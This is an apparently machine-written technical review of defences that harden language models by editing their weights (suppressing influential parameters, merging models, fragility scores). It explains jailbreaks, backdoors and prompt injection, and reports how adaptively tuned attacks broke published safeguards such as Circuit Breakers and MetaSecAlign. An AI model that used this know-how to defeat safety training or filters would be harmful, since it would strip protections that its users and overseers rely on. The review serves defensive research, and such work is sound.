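# Defending language models against adversarial inputs by changing their weights: suppressing influential parameters and merging models

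## Background: adversarial inputs, weights and how a defence is judged

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces either more text or a label, such as "positive review". Its output depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers set by training. A model has from about a hundred million to many billions of them. An adversarial input is one that somebody has written or altered to make the model give a wrong or forbidden output. Many defences leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs or outputs. The defences covered here change the weights instead. Some look for influential parameters, which are weights whose removal or slight change alters the output a lot, as measured by some stated score. They then retrain these weights or suppress them, which means setting them to zero or scaling down their effect. Other defences use model merging, which combines the model's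 weights with those of another model of the same architecture.

Researchers published most of these defences between 2024 and 2026 and tested them mainly on models with about 100 million to 13 billion parameters. The leading commercial systems are much larger, so the results may not carry over to them.

### Weights, attention heads, feed-forward layers and adapters

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. A stack of layers then updates these lists. Each layer usually has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between tokens using several attention heads in parallel. Each head has its own weights, which determine which other tokens it draws on and what it copies from them. The feed-forward part processes each token separately. It multiplies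 the token's list by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Most of the weights in both parts carry out a linear transformation, $Wx + b$, as Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Models are Super Mario*. Here $x$ is the incoming list of numbers, $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a list of constants.

Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of data. Fine-tuning turns a general model into a sentiment classifier, or into a chat model that refuses certain requests. It can change every weight, but freezing the original weights and training a small added set, called an adapter, takes fewer computing resources. The common kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. In an adapter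 of rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. If $W$ is a square matrix with 4,096 rows, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while this adapter holds about 131,000.

### Misspellings, jailbreaks and triggers

Altered text given to a classifier is the oldest of the three kinds of adversarial input in this literature. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, give the usual definition, in which the attacker replaces $x$ by $x' = x + \delta$, where the change $\delta$ stays below some size limit $\epsilon$ and the model's answer for $x'$ differs from its answer for $x$. For images this is literally addition, while for text it means misspelling a word or swapping it for a near synonym, so that a human reader would still give the same label. A sentence of $m$ words with $n$ substitutes for each has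 $(n+1)^m$ variants. For 20 words and 10 substitutes that is more than $10^{20}$, so attack programs search greedily or with heuristics instead of trying them all. These searches still work well, and Altinisik and colleagues cite a drop of almost 90% in accuracy on a set of Yelp reviews.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chat model answer a request it is trained to refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of jailbreak research, describes the attacker as transforming a harmful request that the model would refuse into a prompt that it answers. The new prompt need not resemble the original request, and may be ten times as long or set within a story. There is also no correct label to compare the model's answer with, so a person or another model has to judge whether the answer fulfils the original request.

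Backdoors work differently, because the attacker acts before the model goes into use. The attacker tampers with training data or a published model to plant a hidden behaviour in the weights, and chooses a trigger, such as a rare word, that sets it off. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. In one respect this is the most promising case for a defender who works on weights, since a particular change to the weights introduced the behaviour and reversing that change could in principle remove it. However, the defender usually doesn't know the trigger, and so can't easily check whether the behaviour is gone.

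### Why the weights matter to an attack on the input

Take a linear layer and let the attacker add a change $d$ to its input. The output becomes

$$W(x + d) = Wx + Wd.$$

The first term is what the layer would have produced without the attack. The second is everything the attacker adds, and its size depends on both $W$ and $d$. The larger the weights that multiply the altered part of the input, the more of the change reaches the next layer.

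A model with two weights can show what a defender gains and loses by changing the weights. Suppose a classifier computes the score $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and is right whenever the score is positive. Its weights are $(1, 2)$, and an attacker may move the second feature, $x_2$, by up to 1.5. The input $(1, 0.5)$ scores $1 + 1 = 2$. If the attacker lowers $x_2$ to $-1$, the score falls to $1 - 2 = -1$ and the classifier is wrong.

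The obvious remedy is to shrink the second weight, say to 0.5. The same input then scores 1.25 clean and 0.5 under attack, both of which are correct. But the smaller weight causes errors on some clean inputs. The input $(-0.6, 1)$ used to score 1.4 and now scores $-0.1$, even without an attack.

Averaging two models' weights offers a compromise. A second model with weights $(1.5, 0)$ ignores the second feature, so this attacker cannot defeat it. Averaging its weights with the first model's gives $(1.25, 1)$.

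| Model | Weights | $(1, 0.5)$, clean | $(1, 0.5)$, second feature moved by 1.5 | $(1, 0.5)$, second feature moved by 2 | $(-0.6, 1)$, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.4 |
| Second weight shrunk | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.1 |
| Robust model | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| Average of original and robust | (1.25, 1) | 1.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

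The averaged model gets both clean inputs right, as well as the input attacked by 1.5. But its margins are thin, and it fails when the attacker can move the feature by 2, while the shrunken model is still correct. No model in the table gets $(-0.6, 1)$ right under an attack of 1.5, because the only evidence for the right answer is in the feature that the attacker controls.

Real models stack many such layers with non-linear steps between them, so the arithmetic holds for one layer at a time. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use it to argue that a model that breaks under some change to its weights also breaks under some change to its input. A change $\delta_W$ to the weights shifts the layer's output by $\delta_W x$. If $W$ can produce every possible output, then some change to the input, $\delta_x$, gives exactly the same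 shift, $W\delta_x = \delta_W x$. That input change may not be small, and there may be no real string of words that produces it.

In their experiments, they moved the weights of several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in random directions and found that benchmark scores stayed flat up to a certain distance and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B they estimated, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of random directions did not change the model's safety score at a noise scale of 0.01. When they searched for the worst direction instead, even a small step destroyed every ability they measured. These results suggest that damage is concentrated in a few directions, which makes it look worthwhile for a defender to search for influential parameters, for instance with a fragility score that tries to rank individual weights by how much harm a change to them does. But a harmful direction can involve millions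 of weights at once, so it need not correspond to any short list of them.

### Four ways to merge models

Write $\theta_0$ for all the weights of a pre-trained base model and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ for the weights of $n$ models fine-tuned from it. The simplest merge is weight averaging:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i.$$

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, made this kind of averaging popular. They contrast it with an ensemble, which runs every model on the input and averages the outputs. The two procedures give identical scores in the two-weight example because the model is linear, but they don't in a deep network. The merged model takes no more computation to run than a single model. They fine-tuned an image model 72 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The best single model reached 80.38% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged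 47.83% over five sets of differently drawn or styled images. The plain average of all 72 models reached 79.97% and 51.45%. Averaging thus lowered accuracy slightly on ordinary images and raised it by more on unusual ones, though nobody had designed those images to fool the model.

Task arithmetic works with differences. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define the task vector of a fine-tuned model as $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$, its weights minus those of the model it came from, and build

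$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i,$$

where held-out data decide the scaling factor $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1/n$ this is weight averaging again. The formula also permits subtraction. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

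Adding task vectors runs into interference. One model may have moved a weight up and another moved it down, and a weight that matters to one model may disappear in an average with others that barely touched it. TIES, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues introduced in *TIES-Merging* (2023), deals with this in three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the $k$% of entries with the largest magnitude and set the rest to zero, which gives $\hat\tau_i$. The default is 20%.
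2. Elect a sign. For each weight $p$, take $\gamma^p = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_i \hat\tau_i^p\right)$.
3. Merge. Average only the non-zero entries whose sign agrees with $\gamma^p$, call the result $\tau^p$, and set $\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda\tau$.

Suppose three models have changed one weight by $+0.6$, $-0.2$ and $-0.1$, and all three changes survive trimming. A plain average gives $+0.1$. TIES averages only the changes whose sign matches that of their sum, which is positive here, so it gives $+0.6$ even though two of the three models decreased the weight. A defence made up of many small changes can therefore be lost in the merge, either because trimming removes them or because larger changes of the opposite sign outweigh them.

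DARE, from Yu and colleagues, thins out a task vector before one of the other methods merges it. It sets each entry to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the survivors by $1/(1-p)$:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{(1 - m)\odot\tau}{1-p}, \qquad m_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p),$$

with $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication. The rescaling keeps the expected output of a linear layer the same, since each entry survives with probability $1-p$ and is then larger by exactly the inverse factor. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little loss. Without the rescaling, dropping 30 or 40% already hurt. The trick depends on the changes being small. Fine-tuning mostly moved weights by less than 0.002, whereas continued pre-training moved them by around 0.03, and there DARE stopped working.

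The choice of merging method can determine whether safety training survives the merge. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) merged five LoRA adapters for Qwen 3.5 models. Only one of the adapters was trained for safety. They then measured how often the merged models refused requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts. At 4 billion parameters, simple averaging never produced a refusal rate above 25.5%, however long they trained the adapters, while TIES reached 68.5%.

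### Why merging usually needs a common base

Averaging the weights of two working networks usually doesn't produce a working network if the two were trained separately from scratch. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, took pairs of trained image models and tested the points on the straight line between their weights, $(1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2$ for $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. When both models started from the same pre-trained weights, performance stayed high along the whole line. When both started from random weights, performance dropped clearly in the middle, even if the two had started from the same random weights. Researchers usually say that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights share a basin, a connected region of weights in which the loss (the error that training minimises) stays low.

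Distance is part of the reason. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound for the midpoint of two models:

$$\ell\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ell(\theta_1)+\ell(\theta_2)\right) \le \tfrac{\beta}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\beta$ limits how sharply it curves. Models that have not moved far from a common base are close to each other, so the right-hand side is small. In one of Neyshabur and colleagues' comparisons two fine-tuned models lay 193 units apart and two trained from scratch lay 815 apart.

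The other part is the order of the hidden units. Swapping two units inside a layer, along with the weights leading in and out of them, doesn't change the function the network computes. Two networks trained from scratch will generally have similar units in different places, so averaging them mixes unrelated weights. Pre-training largely fixes the order, which *Model Merging* (2026) gives as a partial explanation for why fine-tuned models connect so well. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) reviews exceptions to the common-base rule, in which researchers reordered the units of independently trained networks until they matched and then averaged the networks with low loss. But TIES and its relatives assume a common base, as *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) notes.

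Long fine-tuning weakens the connection but does not necessarily break it. Kozodoi and colleagues trained adapters for up to five times the optimal number of steps. The barrier between pairs, measured as the highest loss on the line between them minus the average loss at its ends, grew steadily but stayed below 0.35. They suggest that LoRA's small size keeps the models from leaving the basin. The common-base rule poses a risk for defenders, because a second model from the same base may share the first one's weaknesses. Later work examined this risk by attacking merged models with inputs made for other models.

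### Adversarial training as the standard comparison

The established way to harden a model through its weights is adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial inputs paired with the right outputs. In its strict form it solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta,\theta),y)\right].$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ that most raises the current model's loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to withstand it. In the version that Altinisik and colleagues tested on language models, each training step begins with a small random change to the word embeddings. The program then adjusts the change several times in the direction that raises the loss, shrinking it whenever it exceeds $\epsilon$, and updates the weights on the clean and altered text together. The extra passes take a lot of computation,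 which is the main argument for trying pruning or merging instead.

Altering embeddings avoids the search through possible words, but the altered embeddings may not match any real text. Developers can instead generate adversarial sentences once and add them to the training data, or generate new ones during training. Altinisik and colleagues found that these text-based methods gave better robustness in sentiment analysis, while the embedding method improved accuracy more on new, unaltered text. They describe the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy as well established, but it is less settled than that, since they also cite work in which adversarial examples improved accuracy on clean text, perhaps only because they enlarged the training set.

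### What the studies measure

For classifiers, the basic measures are clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs a model gets right, and accuracy under attack, the share of adversarial inputs it gets right. For jailbreaks and backdoors, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants. Definitions of success vary, and studies of classifiers often count only inputs that the model got right before the attack. Under that definition, a fall from 90% clean accuracy to 45% under attack is a success rate of 50%.

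Xu and colleagues also define a defence success rate, $(\alpha - \alpha_d)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the attack success rate without the defence and $\alpha_d$ is the rate with it. This measure needs to be read alongside the attack success rates themselves, because a fall from 50% to 10% and a fall from 5% to 1% both score 0.8.

These figures mean little without a measure of how much the defence harms ordinary performance, since a chat model that answers everything with a polite, empty sentence has an attack success rate of zero. Xu and colleagues therefore compare performance on harmless tasks with and without the defence. Tests of chat models should also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. A general knowledge test can miss it entirely. The automatic judges used to decide whether a jailbreak worked can also introduce errors,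 because they are themselves models and an attack can cause them to give the wrong verdict. For that reason, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked their successful attacks by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

### Attacks designed against the defence

Suppose an attacker can move either feature of the two-weight classifier by 1.5, but not both. With the original weights $(1, 2)$, the better attack is to move the second feature, which lowers the score to $-1$. Moving the first only lowers it to 0.5. The defender then switches to the average, $(1.25, 1)$, and tests it by replaying the old attack. The score is 0.25, so the defence appears to work. But an attacker who looks at the new weights can move the first feature instead and lower the score to $-0.125$.

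A defence that changes a model's weights can look stronger than it is if it is tested only on adversarial inputs made for the original model. Those inputs are only a transfer attack on the new model, and they may fail because they were made for the old weights. In an adaptive attack, someone who knows the defence designs or re-runs the attack against the defended model. How much the attacker can see also matters. Nasr and colleagues separate white-box access, which includes the weights and gradients, from black-box access, where the attacker sees output probabilities or only the output.

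Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Three of the defences are especially relevant here because they change the model's weights, by training on examples of attacks. One of them, MetaSecAlign, protects against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks against it succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark and 96% of the time when tuned. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on 100% of HarmBench. Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image models, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Only training that searched for new attacks at every step made those models robust, and only to the kind of attack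 it had searched for.

The gap can be smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate, averaged over a set of defences on Qwen3-4B, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 points. The adaptive attackers could observe only the defended system's behaviour, not its weights.

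A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence is safe, because a better attacker may exist. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the combined efforts of people in a competition with more than 500 participants succeeded in all of them.

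## Measuring fragile parameters and protecting them in a merge: FI, 2026

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breach in the Shield*, proposed a score called first-order local influence, or FI, to find the weights that matter so that a defender can suppress or protect them. Working with models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, they computed FI for individual weights and for parts of the input, then used it to choose which weights a merge should leave alone. They never attacked the merged models, so the paper doesn't offer a tested defence. But every method that edits selected weights needs some score like FI, and a high score is easy to misread.

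### Three scores for one weight

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question and assigns probability $p$ to its chosen answer. Let $f = -\log p$, which grows as $p$ falls, and let $g = \partial f/\partial w$ be the rate at which $f$ changes with respect to a weight $w$.

The Jacobian norm is the length of this gradient, so for a single weight it is $|g|$. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), Novak and colleagues applied a norm of this kind to the inputs of image classifiers and found that it helped predict how well a network would do on new images.

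Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, multiplied the gradient by the weight, which gives the score $|w\,g|$. If the network uses $cw$ in place of $w$, then $c = 1$ leaves the weight unchanged and $c = 0$ removes it. The slope of the loss with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ is $wg$, so the score estimates how much removing the weight would change the loss. The estimate is rough because a slope is only reliable for small changes, and removal changes the weight by 100%. Lee and colleagues computed the score before training and kept the connections that scored highest. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, later applied it to chat models, averaging it over a set of prompts and responses.

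FI also starts from the gradient, but compares the change in $f$ with the distance that the model's whole set of answer probabilities travels. It is the squared change in $f$ divided by the square of that distance, for a very small change in whichever direction makes the ratio largest. In closed form,

$$\mathrm{FI} = \nabla f^{\top} G^{-1}\, \nabla f, \qquad G = \sum_y P(y)\, \nabla \log P(y)\, \nabla \log P(y)^{\top}.$$

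Here $\nabla f$ collects the gradients for all the weights or input values under study, and the sum runs over the possible answers $y$. The matrix $G$, called the metric, converts a change in the weights into a distance between probability distributions. $G$ is the Fisher information matrix, which is also often abbreviated FI but is different from the FI measure in this section. When $G$ has no inverse, Dai and colleagues use a decomposition that keeps only the directions in which the probabilities change.

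Shu and Zhu introduced the score in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a study of image classifiers. They wanted to compare parts of a network whose weights have very different scales, such as a convolution layer and a normalisation layer. They proved that FI stays the same under any smooth, reversible re-expression of the weights, whereas the Jacobian norm changes when the same weights are measured in different units. Dai and colleagues present this invariance as one of FI's main advantages.

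Their other argument is that FI uses the probabilities and gradients of all the possible answers, while the Jacobian norm and SNIP use only the gradient for the chosen one. The other answers matter because a model that gives 90% to its choice is steadier than one that gives it 30% and has three rivals at 20 or 25%.

### What the formula gives for a single weight

The formula has an awkward consequence when applied to one weight at a time. The derivation below is this report's own, not from Dai and colleagues' paper.

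Suppose there are two possible answers, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and that raising the weight changes the first at a rate $d$. The second must then change at the rate $-d$, because the two add up to 1. The log-probabilities change at rates $d/p$ and $-d/(1-p)$, so

$$G = p\left(\frac{d}{p}\right)^2 + (1-p)\left(\frac{d}{1-p}\right)^2 = \frac{d^2}{p(1-p)}, \qquad \mathrm{FI} = \frac{(d/p)^2}{G} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

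The rate $d$ has cancelled. At $p = 0.8$, every weight that has any effect at all scores 0.25. Two invented weights show how far this departs from the other scores:

| | Value $w$ | Gradient $g$ | Jacobian norm | SNIP | FI at $p = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Second weight | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

A small change to the second weight affects $f$ ten times as much as the same change to the first, but removing the first would change $f$ about twenty times as much as removing the second. FI is the same for both because it doesn't depend on the units in which a weight is measured, and a weight that acts ten times as strongly as another is mathematically equivalent to the other measured in units ten times as large. But a defender assessing a single weight would mostly want to know how strongly it acts.

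With more than two answers the scores do differ. Write $p_1$ for the probability of the chosen answer and $d_y$ for the rate at which the weight changes each probability $p_y$. Then

$$\mathrm{FI} = \frac{d_1^2/p_1^2}{\sum_y d_y^2/p_y} \le \frac{1-p_1}{p_1}.$$

Multiplying every $d_y$ by a thousand still doesn't change the score, which depends only on which probabilities the weight moves and in what proportions. Suppose four answers have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A weight that moves probability from the first answer evenly to the other three scores 0.43, the maximum. A weight that moves it to only one of them scores 0.18, and one that only moves probability among those three scores 0. Yet a smaller shift is enough to change the model's answer when all the probability goes to one alternative, which ties with the first answer after a shift of 0.3, compared with 0.45 for an even spread.

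This matters in practice because Dai and colleagues scored weights one by one, not in groups, as their appendix shows by giving each weight's perturbation a dimension of 1. An earlier version of *Breach in the Shield* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the same procedure and averages the scores over a dataset. Averaging does not restore the weight's strength, which has already cancelled in each example. All weights that affect every example get the same average when there are two possible answers. With four, the questions that the model is unsure about dominate the average, since a question answered at $p = 0.3$ can contribute up to 2.33 and one answered at $p = 0.9$ at most 0.11.

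Damping would make a difference. If they had added a small constant $\lambda$ to $G$ before inverting it, the two-answer score would become

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{G}{G+\lambda},$$

which is close to zero for weak weights and close to the maximum for strong ones. On any one question, the ranking would then match that of the Jacobian norm. A cut-off that treats very small gradients as zero would do something similar. Neither version of the paper mentions damping or a cut-off, and the published version links to no code that could settle the matter.

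Some evidence suggests that the computation differed from the formula. The maximum of $(1-p)/p$ holds for any number of weights or input values perturbed together. In an example from the 2025 version, Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, chose its answer with $p = 0.72$, so no pixel should have scored above 0.39, but Dai and colleagues report scores up to 4.9. The variation between pixels is also hard to explain. A colour pixel has three values, and four answer probabilities that add up to 1 can move in three independent directions, so by the formula almost every pixel should reach the maximum exactly and the map of scores should be flat. Dai and colleagues may have used raw probabilities for the answer letters without rescaling them to add up to 1. That would raise the maximum to one over the raw probability, but a weight's strength would still cancel.

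### Attacking the dimensions with high scores

The scores were informative, although it is unclear exactly how they were computed. Dai and colleagues first tested them on the input embeddings, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. They picked the 0.1% of embedding dimensions with the highest scores, a handful of numbers per token, and shifted them in the direction that made the model's chosen answer less likely. They repeated this with dimensions chosen by other scores and with dimensions chosen at random. The table gives accuracy averaged over business, geography, culture and law questions.

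| Dimensions perturbed | Pythia-1B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.290 | 0.767 | 0.823 |
| Random | 0.288 | 0.760 | 0.818 |
| Highest SNIP | 0.262 | 0.669 | 0.746 |
| Highest Jacobian norm | 0.245 | 0.623 | 0.746 |
| Highest FI | 0.240 | 0.608 | 0.737 |

The large gap is between random dimensions and those chosen by any of the three scores. FI's lead over the Jacobian norm is 1.5 points on the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.9 on the larger one, with no margin of error reported. Pythia-1B started close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its results add little. The attack also changes the embeddings directly, so it may not be reproducible with real text.

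FI's lead looked much larger on images, at least with the oldest model. Masking the ten highest-scoring pixels cut Qwen-VL's accuracy at recognising actions from 0.814 to 0.320 with FI and to 0.668 with the Jacobian norm. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy fell from 0.890 to 0.768 with FI and 0.778 with the Jacobian norm. These results need some caution because the 2025 version describes the masked areas in the Qwen-VL test as ten patches and the 2026 version as ten pixels, though the accuracies are nearly identical. The 2026 table also lists the same unmasked accuracies for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models in all four categories, which looks like a copying error.

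### Zeroing the weights with high scores

When Dai and colleagues set the 1% of weights with the highest FI to zero, accuracy on MMLU's geography questions fell below chance, while zeroing a random 5% made little difference. On Qwen2-7B, zeroing the 2 to 3% of weights with the highest FI cut performance by up to 75%. In the 2025 version, they drew the random weights from those with lower FI, so they were comparing the top of the ranking with the rest.

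The results in their appendix tables are less clear-cut. For these, they used Alpaca-Eval, a set of open-ended instructions, and estimated each weight's FI from the first five tokens of ten sampled responses to each instruction. They then measured the word overlap between a model's answers before and after zeroing, which is 1 for an intact model, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each cell gives the result for high-FI weights, then for random weights.

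| Model | Overlap, 6% zeroed | Overlap, 10% zeroed | Win rate, intact | Win rate, 6% zeroed | Win rate, 10% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.09 / 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0.09 / 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.06 / 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 / 0.40 | 0.00 / 0.19 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.09 / 0.41 | 0.01 / 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.03 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.20 |
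| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.18 / 0.40 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.04 |

Qwen2 7B fits the headline result well, but the Llama models don't fit it at 6%. There, removing the highest-scoring weights was only slightly worse than removing random ones, and Llama 3 8B even won a little more often without its high-FI weights. The gap becomes clear only at 8 or 10%. The results for Llama 2 13B with random weights removed are hard to believe, because its overlap goes from 0.43 at 8% to 0.68 at 10% and then to 0.19 at 12%. Removing more weights should not repair a model, and the stated margins of 0.06 and 0.01 are too small to explain the jump.

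LLaVA-1.5-13B, which also takes images, was even more robust. With 5% of its weights removed, the high-FI and random versions differed by 1 to 5 points across four kinds of question. At 15%, the high-FI version scored between 0.25 and 0.40 and the random version between 0.61 and 0.71. How much a model depends on a small set of weights therefore seems to vary greatly between models and tests.

Dai and colleagues compared FI with SNIP and the Jacobian norm on inputs, but on weights they compared it only with random choice. Comparing it with other scores on weights would matter most for the derivation above, because random choice is easy to beat and a simpler score might beat it by more than FI does.

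In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) ranked weights by $-wg$, which is SNIP's product with its sign kept. Their theoretical reason for using the product is that it measures how the loss responds when a weight changes by a given percentage. Zeroing about 1,500 weights chosen this way in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, or 0.5 per million, reduced scores to nearly zero on most of their coding, maths and common-sense tests. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size alone, or by gradient alone, did far less damage. With 8,000 weights removed, Qwen3-4B responded to an arithmetic problem about a boy called Greg by repeating his name.

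One per cent is 10,000 weights per million, thousands of times as many as Datta and colleagues needed. The two teams used different models and mostly different kinds of test, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, FI's top 1% may have contained a few critical weights among many that hardly mattered.

### Protecting weights during a merge

Merging changes almost every weight, including the fragile ones. Dai and colleagues therefore tried to protect the weights with the highest FI. They merged Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model. Both started as Qwen2.5-7B, so they had the common base that merging usually needs.

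The procedure for plain averaging and task arithmetic has three steps:

1. List the top $k$% of weights by FI in each of the two models.
2. Merge the models in the usual way.
3. Wherever a position is on only one model's list, put back that model's own value. Positions on both lists keep the merged value.

TIES trims small changes and then resolves conflicts of sign. In one variant, changes on a model's list escape trimming. In a second, they override the other model's conflicting changes. Dai and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 1 to 10 and chose among them using validation data. They then tested the merged models on MMLU's maths and health questions, where the two original models had scored 0.616 and 0.724 in their own fields.

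| Merge | Maths | Health | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.534 | 0.514 | 0.524 |
| Averaging, protected | 0.543 | 0.522 | 0.533 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.577 | 0.597 | 0.587 |
| Task arithmetic, protected | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.586 |
| TIES | 0.565 | 0.596 | 0.581 |
| TIES, protected from trimming | 0.583 | 0.606 | 0.595 |
| TIES, protected in conflicts | 0.566 | 0.601 | 0.584 |

Protection improved averaging by 0.9 points and TIES by up to 1.4, but did not help task arithmetic. Without protection, task arithmetic scored 6.3 points higher than averaging. The best merged model still scored 3.3 points below the maths specialist and 11.8 below the medical one.

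Gains of about a point are hard to interpret. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 0.58 has a standard error of about 1.6 points, although comparing two models on the same questions is more precise. The protected merges also had more settings to tune. With six values for the scaling factor and ten for $k$, protected TIES could have had up to 60 combinations, while plain TIES had six. No experiment tested restoring a random $k$% of the weights. In a plain average, restoring any weight to one specialist's value undoes some of the dilution, so part of the gain may be unrelated to FI.

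Protection also works against the purpose of merging, because each protected position keeps what one model learned and discards the other's contribution. When Dai and colleagues merged models by averaging, accuracy first rose and then fell as they protected more weights.

Other merging methods use sensitivity differently. *Sens-Merging* (2025) uses it to set the merging coefficients, so that some layers and some models count for more than others. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) guides the merge with the record of squared gradients that the training program already keeps. That record retains the size of the gradients, which FI cancels for a single weight.

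The larger problem for a defender is that the test measured only knowledge of maths and medicine. Nobody gave the merged models misspelled text, jailbreaks or triggers, or designed an attack against the protected weights. Keeping a fragile weight at its old value preserves whatever the weight did before, which could include passing on an attacker's change to the input.

### Fragile weights and harmful weights

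In the zeroing experiments, models that lost their highest-scoring weights could no longer answer questions, as one would expect if they relied most on those weights. This is good evidence against treating a fragile weight as a vulnerability and removing it.

A weight can let an attack through and still be useful, like the larger weight in the two-weight classifier. Scores computed on ordinary questions can't separate these two roles. To find the weights that matter a lot under attack and little otherwise, a defender would need scores from both ordinary and adversarial inputs. Suppressing weights with high SNIP scores could also weaken a chat model's safeguards, since Wei and colleagues found that some of those weights carry them.

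Retraining influential weights is gentler than removing them, and I-Guard, a 2025 defence for classifiers, does this using its own score to select the weights. But a weight isn't necessarily a good one to retrain just because it is influential, either. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) studied single weights whose removal wrecks a model. In OLMo-1B, zeroing them raised perplexity more than 3,600-fold and cut accuracy on four-choice science questions to 27%, close to guessing.

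They identified such weights in this model by size, so they then trained only the 4,096 largest and froze everything else. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, and an ordinary LoRA adapter on the attention layers raised it to about 67%. Subramanian and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, so a lower one might have done less damage to such sensitive weights. They also found that size is an unreliable guide to importance. In five other models, zeroing the weights picked out by their size-based method had no measurable effect.

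## Retraining the parameters that mislead a classifier: I-Guard, 2025

In 2022 two groups of researchers found that a classifier could become harder to fool if fine-tuning updated only some of its weights. I-Guard tries to identify the weights that cause a classifier's mistakes on misspelt text and retrains only the parts of the model that contain them.

### Two precedents from 2022

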